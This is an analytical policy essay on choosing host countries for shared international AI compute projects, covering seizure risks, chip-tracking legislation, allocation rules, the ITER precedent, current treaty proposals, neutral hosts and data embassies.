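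The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to stop smuggling to China. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone somewhere illegally. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a company expecting an inspection could move the evidence first. For a shared cluster, the larger gap is that the quoted text requires a way to locate a chip but not a way to turn it off.

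It is also unclear how easily the industry could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia is a member of the association and has reason to let it object on the company's behalf.

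The requirement would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so chips installed in the United States would not need a security mechanism. Remote shutdown built on this system would work against every host except the United States, which has the most computing power. A treaty for a shared project would have to require the same controls there, and the other partners would want to inspect how American companies had built them.

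### Why hosts could prepare and owners could refuse

A host could stockpile spare chips before seizing a cluster. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, a cluster of 100,000 B200 chips would need about 18,000 spares to stay at full size for two years. At the $75,000 per chip that Cao and colleagues derive from the price of a full system, the spares would cost $1.35 billion, against $7.5 billion for the original chips. The owners might not notice the stockpile, because operators need spare capacity anyway. Cui and colleagues estimate that they need 5 to 20 percent to cope with ordinary faults, which would replace seven months to two years of losses at that failure rate. The owners could keep the spares in another country and deliver them monthly, though this would delay some normal repairs. Stockpiling would raise the host's relative strength after a year only from 40 to 43 percent, because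 it does little to offset the rivals' growth.

States may also refuse to depend on rivals for something they consider essential. Egan reports that even close American allies have called for AI compute from outside the United States, partly because Washington's January 2025 caps on chip exports showed that it was willing and able to restrict access. A remote lock would add to those worries, because the owners could use it to get their way in a dispute over trade or unpaid dues, and a hacker who stole enough signing keys could stop every site at once. The same countries might accept a lock if they held some of the keys and it applied equally to sites in the United States, but those are the conditions Washington is least likely to grant.

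Slow decay also does little against a host that needs the cluster for only a few weeks. With annual losses of 9 percent and 2.3-fold annual growth, a seized cluster still has 96 percent of its relative strength after 17 days, long enough for a million H100s to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch. After three months it has 79 percent. A host that only wants to run a model already on the site might have what it needs on the first day. Russia's airlines kept flying their leased aircraft for years without Western parts, which suggests that a host can tolerate considerable wear if the property is useful from the start.

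The seized cluster's relative strength would halve in about nine months, and this decay may encourage the host to act faster. A government that had already accepted the consequences of a seizure would have good reason to use the cluster for whatever produced results soonest, including hacking or a military project it might otherwise have postponed. A short license carries a milder version of this risk, because the host has less time to act. Owners who rely on withholding parts would therefore still need their own clusters during the first months, when the seized cluster is strongest.

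## Choosing host states

The members of a shared project must agree on which countries will host its sites. The 1946 consultants left that choice to negotiators, and the UN delegates who discussed quotas never named a country. Applying each possible rule to the same example is a simple way to compare them.

### Five rules and five members

Suppose two rivals, A and B, and three smaller countries, C, D and E, build a shared project with 120 units of compute. A also has 60 units of its own, B has 30 and each smaller country has 5. A pays for half of the project and so buys 60 of the shared units. B pays for a fifth (24 units) and each smaller country pays for a tenth (12 units).

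They could share out the sites in at least five ways:

- With equal shares, every country hosts 24 units.
- With shares by contribution, every country hosts what it paid for.
- With offsetting shares, the rival with less compute of its own hosts more. B hosts 60 units, A hosts 30 and each smaller country hosts 10.
- With neutral hosts, each smaller country hosts 40 units and the rivals host none.
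- With an exchange, every country hosts 24 units, and each rival also moves half of its own compute to the other's soil.

The table counts everything on each country's soil, as the 1946 test does. The last three columns assume that the project breaks up and every host keeps what is on its soil. They show how many units each country gains or loses compared with what it owned before, including the share of the project it paid for.

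| Rule | A's soil | B's soil | Each smaller country's soil | A's gain | B's gain | Each smaller country's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 84 | 54 | 29 | −36 | 0 | +12 |
| Shares by contribution | 120 | 54 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offsetting shares | 90 | 90 | 15 | −30 | +36 | −2 |
| Neutral hosts | 60 | 30 | 45 | −60 | −24 | +28 |
| Exchange | 69 | 69 | 29 | −51 | +15 | +12 |

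Sharing by contribution gives no country extra chips from a breakup, so a country that pays for half the project would like it. But A would then have 120 units against 105 for the other four combined, so the rule fails the 1946 test even if all four oppose A. B would refuse it. The smaller countries might accept it if they trusted A more than B.

Equal shares do better. A would have 84 units against 141 if all the other countries opposed it, but against only 54 if the smaller countries stayed out of the dispute. If C sided with A, the two would have 113 against 112. B would therefore have to be very sure that the smaller countries would oppose A before it signed. A might also refuse to sign, since it would pay for half of the project and host only a fifth of it.

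Offsetting shares come closest to what the 1946 consultants wanted. Neither rival could get ahead of the other by seizing the sites it hosts, even if the smaller countries did nothing. A would almost certainly refuse, though, because a breakup would leave B with 36 units that other members had paid for.

This conflict arises whenever one rival starts with more compute. A rule that equalizes the rivals rewards the weaker one for breaking up the project, while a rule that rewards neither preserves the stronger one's lead. To avoid the conflict, the weaker rival would have to pay for the larger share it hosts. If B paid for 60 units and A for 30, offsetting shares would make the rivals equal and neither would gain from a breakup, but B would pay twice as much as A, which is richer.

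If neutral countries host the facilities, neither rival has any on its own territory to seize. A's own lead over B does not change, but each smaller country then has more compute than B. If C sided with B, the two would have 75 units of compute against A's 60.

If each rival moves half of its own compute to the other, both always end up hosting the same amount, half of A's compute and half of B's. But if A has 60 units and B has 30, B receives 30 and gives up only 15, so B would profit from seizing A's units. If each moved 15 units instead, neither would gain from a seizure. That would deter seizure but leave A with its lead.

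Compute held abroad as a hostage also loses its deterrent value quickly. If a rival's compute grew 2.2 to 3.3 times in a year and it kept all its new chips at home, the half it had sent abroad would be only 15 to 23 percent of its total by the end of the year. A rival that planned to break the agreement could wait until then. The security services of both countries would also object, since neither country could safely run a secret model on a site that the other controls.

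### The contest over ITER

Governments have bargained over a single shared site before, and the best-documented recent case is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor now under construction at Cadarache in southern France. In 2003 the project had six members and two finalist sites, Cadarache and Rokkasho in northern Japan. At a meeting that December, the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese site, while China and Russia backed the French one. The European Union and Japan each backed their own site, which left the members tied three to three for 18 months. The Europeans talked of going ahead without Japan.

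The EU and Japan broke the tie in spring 2005 by working out what the host would pay and what the losing candidate would receive before deciding which of them would host. Neither could ask for too much, because it might end up in the other role. In June the ITER members chose Cadarache.

To host the reactor, the EU took on half of the construction cost, and the other five members took on a tenth each. These shares fell slightly when India joined. Japan paid a tenth of the cost but received a fifth of the staff posts and the right to nominate the first director-general. The EU also agreed to buy some of its share of the components from Japanese industry. The EU and Japan set up a joint research program in Japan, partly at Rokkasho, to which Europe contributed 339 million euros in 2005 prices. That was about 7 percent of the reactor's expected construction cost, then roughly 5 billion euros.

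Before competing with Japan, the EU chose between its own candidate sites, including Vandellòs in Spain. Spain gave way and got the headquarters of the agency that supplies Europe's share of the reactor, which left the EU with a single site.

ITER supports making a host pay more than its partners, and it shows that modest concessions can satisfy a disappointed candidate. It is weaker evidence about how rivals would share a frontier cluster. Japan wanted contracts, jobs and prestige, and Europe could offer all three. Nobody feared that France would seize the reactor, since the experiment would bring no quick military gain, and all the members make parts at home and share the results. A country that lost the contest for an AI site to a rival would probably ask for a second site or a copy of the model, and a research program and some extra staff posts would not replace either.

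The delay would also do much more damage. At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute would grow three- to sixfold during an 18-month deadlock, so the disputed cluster would become much less valuable.

The 2006 ITER treaty lets other members leave after ten years but does not let the host leave at all. This rule is worth copying because it keeps the host from lawfully presenting a takeover of the site as a withdrawal. The treaty has also survived Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, with Russia remaining a member and continuing to deliver components to France.

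### Projects with the United States as main host

Most current American-centered designs treat the United States as the necessary host and the country most likely to break the deal. Forethought would put half of the project's compute there because the country would otherwise have little reason to join, and because electricity is generally cheaper there than in other likely founding countries. The other half would go to the eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

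This division seems to match contribution only for the United States, which would own 52 percent of the project and host half of it. The other founders would own 15 percent and host the other half, so they would gain a great deal from a breakup. Other countries and companies, including China if it joined, could own up to a third and would host nothing.

The plain-English treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves the choice of the other hosts open. It requires half of the compute to be on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so one country could host that entire half. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but the list of them does not include locations. Unless the members added locations to the list, the United States could choose its partners' sites with its own 52 percent of the votes.

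The treaty text also has no clause on seizure or withdrawal. Enforcement is a major decision, and the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never vote to enforce the agreement against the United States. This revives the old argument about the veto. Forethought wants shutdown switches and split weights to guard against an American takeover, but they appear only in the design summary, not in the draft treaty. The treaty would also be temporary, and a permanent one would be due within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The members might therefore have to renegotiate who hosts what just after one of them had AGI running on its soil.

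Forethought advises a few smaller democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington. ITER offers some support for this, since the Europeans chose between their own candidate sites before they competed with Japan.

The 50 percent figure has a precedent in the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, since withdrawn. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and barred them from putting more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. It applied to companies, not governments, and the United States could cancel it alone, but it shows that a government can write a workable location rule as percentages of a growing total.

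*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes developing AGI through one or more ordinary companies rather than through a new international body. The companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including governments that are rivals of the host, and a single foreign country might own as much as 20 percent. The companies would put a significant portion of their data centers abroad, as far as security allowed, so that the American government would know it could not seize everything.

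In Bostrom's scheme, seizure is also a remedy. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could, as a last resort, take the data centers on their own soil. The consultants reasoned in much the same way about plants in 1946. But Bostrom does not specify how much compute would go abroad or to which countries, and he offers no remedy if a foreign host seizes its site while the United States is keeping its promises. Several countries would hold keys to his proposed remote shutdown, but it covers only data centers in the United States.

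### What a host government's promise is worth

Bostrom's scheme relies more than the others on the host government's assurances. The United States would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. He would like these promises in laws and treaties but thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. He also expects wealthy and influential shareholders inside the United States to oppose a seizure, much as multinational companies in risky countries bring in prominent local families as co-investors.

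American history gives this some support. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, largely because Congress had not authorized the seizure. But Congress could authorize a future seizure, since no Congress can bind its successors and American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. The Constitution also lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Foreign investors would then get their money back but lose their influence over the model, just as AerCap's insurers could pay for its airliners but not return them.

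Bostrom recognizes that a government would be tempted to seize an AGI company. American defense contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, might be blamed for mass unemployment and could be earning enormous profits, so it would have far fewer defenders in Congress. Promises not to seize it would therefore be weakest when it had become most valuable.

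### A project of middle powers

The Oxford plan by Abecassis and colleagues is for a partnership without the United States or China. It would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, because researchers work better when enough of them are in one place and concentrated compute still performs somewhat better. Members could contribute money, hardware, data or staff, and their rights to use the models would depend on what they gave. The partnership would minimize its use of compute in non-member countries.

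The plan leaves the choice of hosts to the founding members and gives no rule for it. Since some members would host nothing, the founders would soon have to decide what to pay them, a question that also arose at ITER. The plan also has no provision for a member that turns against the others. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider could use its physical control of the hardware to tamper with a model or cut off access. A member that hosts the main cluster has the same control over its partners' work.

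This omission is reasonable for a group like the present EU, whose members have many other ways to hurt each other. It would matter more if the partnership expanded to countries with little else in common, or if the models became valuable enough to strain old alliances.

### Agreements between the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to stop the technology instead of sharing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Within 120 days, every country would move any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, though the owners could keep their chips. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within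 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no quotas. Each country's chips would stay on its own soil, so the United States would keep its lead. The draft would concentrate the chips so that other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them by force to stop a violation. The 1946 consultants instead wanted to spread plants out so that a seizure would not matter.

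MIRI's draft covers broken agreements in more detail than any other current design. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, other parties may sabotage its projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The remaining parties promise not to retaliate on that state's behalf. A withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its chips to approved sites abroad or destroy them.

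Under the withdrawal clause, a host that leaves is supposed to lose its facilities, whereas the usual problem is that it keeps them. But the chips would still be on its soil during the notice period, and a government that had decided to cheat would not give notice. Enforcement would then mean attacking the host, which is frightening if the host is the United States or China. Either country could also block a special inspection of itself, because these inspections need the consent of the draft's Executive Council, which initially consists of only those two countries.

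Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which countries move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which would confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The draft does not adopt this idea or suggest any hosts.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and put nearly all chips, old and new, in licensed sites that the other side could audit. Other countries that followed the rules would receive benefits, including data centers on their territory.

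According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, an arrangement the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's chips would be next door to its rival, which could destroy them if the agreement failed. This is the exchange from the example, except that a smaller country hosts the chips. The threat could matter fairly often, since by Friedman's account the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

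Friedman objects that exposed data centers may encourage the attack they are supposed to prevent, because their owners could lose them in a false alarm. He compares them unfavorably with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. The comparison is only partly fair, because a government that expects to lose its missiles can fire them, but it can do little with a data center in the last hour and so has less reason to rush. Still, the side that strikes first might destroy its rival's chips and rescue some of its own, which is enough to make a crisis dangerous.

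His other, more practical objection is that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although their governments have interests of their own and would want something in return for making their countries targets.

### Neutral hosts

The case for a neutral host is that it would gain little from seizing a facility. A small state may lack the engineers to train a model and the spare parts to keep a large cluster running, and it has fewer reasons to want a military lead. But running a finished model takes much less skill, so a small host could still use one for hacking or sell a copy of its weights to a larger country.

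The greater danger is outside pressure on the host. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, is based in Belgium. The EU opposed the sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018, but SWIFT cut off a number of Iranian banks that November after Washington threatened it with penalties. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Netherlands did not renew the license that the Dutch company ASML needed to ship its most advanced chipmaking machine to China. Both countries were American allies rather than neutral states, but they were also rich and well protected. A poorer host next to a great power would probably find such pressure harder to resist.

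Mongolia is an extreme example. It is landlocked between China and Russia and sells most of its exports to China. Every replacement part for an American data center there would have to cross Chinese or Russian land or airspace. China could stop the deliveries without touching the site, and Mongolia could truthfully claim that it had kept its side of the agreement. A site like Colossus 2 would also use roughly as much electricity as the whole country does now.

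The members could allow for this by counting each host together with the rival most able to pressure it. Suppose in the example that A has influence over C, B has influence over D, and neither has influence over E. With 40 units each in C, D and E, A and C together would have 105 units, and B and D together would have 75. To make the two sides equal, the members would have to put 30 more units in D than in C. With 25 in C, 55 in D and 40 in E, for example, each side would have 90. That brings back offsetting shares, and A would object for the same reason as before.

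Hosts would also want protection. Brookings warns that the United States might take on new defense commitments if training clusters that are slow to rebuild become concentrated abroad, and compares this with the dependence on chipmaking in Taiwan. A US guarantee would make a small host safer from China, but China would no longer see the host as neutral. A joint guarantee from the United States and China would avoid this problem, but it would be least reliable during a dispute between them, when the host would need it most.

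A host state's neutrality can change as well. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That may have been the right decision, but a Russian cluster in Geneva would have looked much less secure afterward.

### Host agreements and digital embassies

A host agreement is a treaty that gives an organization special rights on a state's territory. Under ITER's agreement, which is typical, French officials may not enter its premises without consent, and its staff have certain immunities. But ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up the reactor's assembly while it sought answers about radiation shielding and other matters. Nobody considered this a seizure. A host could stop a training run in much the same way, for good or bad reasons, without breaking any promise to protect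 the premises.

Some governments have gone further with digital embassies, also called data embassies, which are data centers that have some of the protection of a diplomatic mission. In 2017 Estonia, which feared losing its government records in a cyberattack or an invasion, agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups of its essential databases there. Luxembourg's government owns the building, but its officials may not enter the Estonian rooms without Estonia's permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies use data centers in the kingdom under another country's law.

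These arrangements are useful against court orders, police searches and demands for data. But Estonia's backups in Luxembourg are a poor guide to a frontier cluster. They take up little space, Luxembourg has no use for them, and Estonia keeps the originals at home. A cluster needs enormous amounts of the host's electricity, and almost any government could use its chips.

The legal protection given to embassies can fail in a crisis. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state may not enter a foreign embassy without consent and must protect it even in wartime. In November 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government endorsed them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the embassy and release the staff, but Iran ignored it. The United States got its leverage from freezing Iranian assets, and the last 52 hostages went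 home after 444 days under a deal that released billions of dollars of those assets.

In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off relations but did not get him back.

Such cases are rare, probably mainly because of reciprocity. A government that storms an embassy puts its own embassies at risk. A digital embassy has this protection only if the host also has something valuable on the owner's soil. Estonia does not host Luxembourg's computers, and a Gulf state with an American cluster would have no equivalent cluster in the United States, though it might have large investments there that Washington could freeze. If rivals hosted each other's compute, they would have this reciprocity, but each could also seize the other's chips.

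Host agreements can also make a gradual takeover easier to recognize. A rule that nobody may enter without consent makes the arrival of police an obvious breach. Most of the slower methods happen outside the facility, so the agreement would have to list them too. It could set a minimum supply of electricity, a deadline for deciding on engineers' visas and a limit on how long customs may hold spare parts. Three days without enough power might count as interference, whatever the host's explanation, and allow the owners to stop renewing the chips' licenses. A heat wave or a storm would sometimes trigger the rule by accident, so the owners' response would have to be easy to reverse once the power came back.
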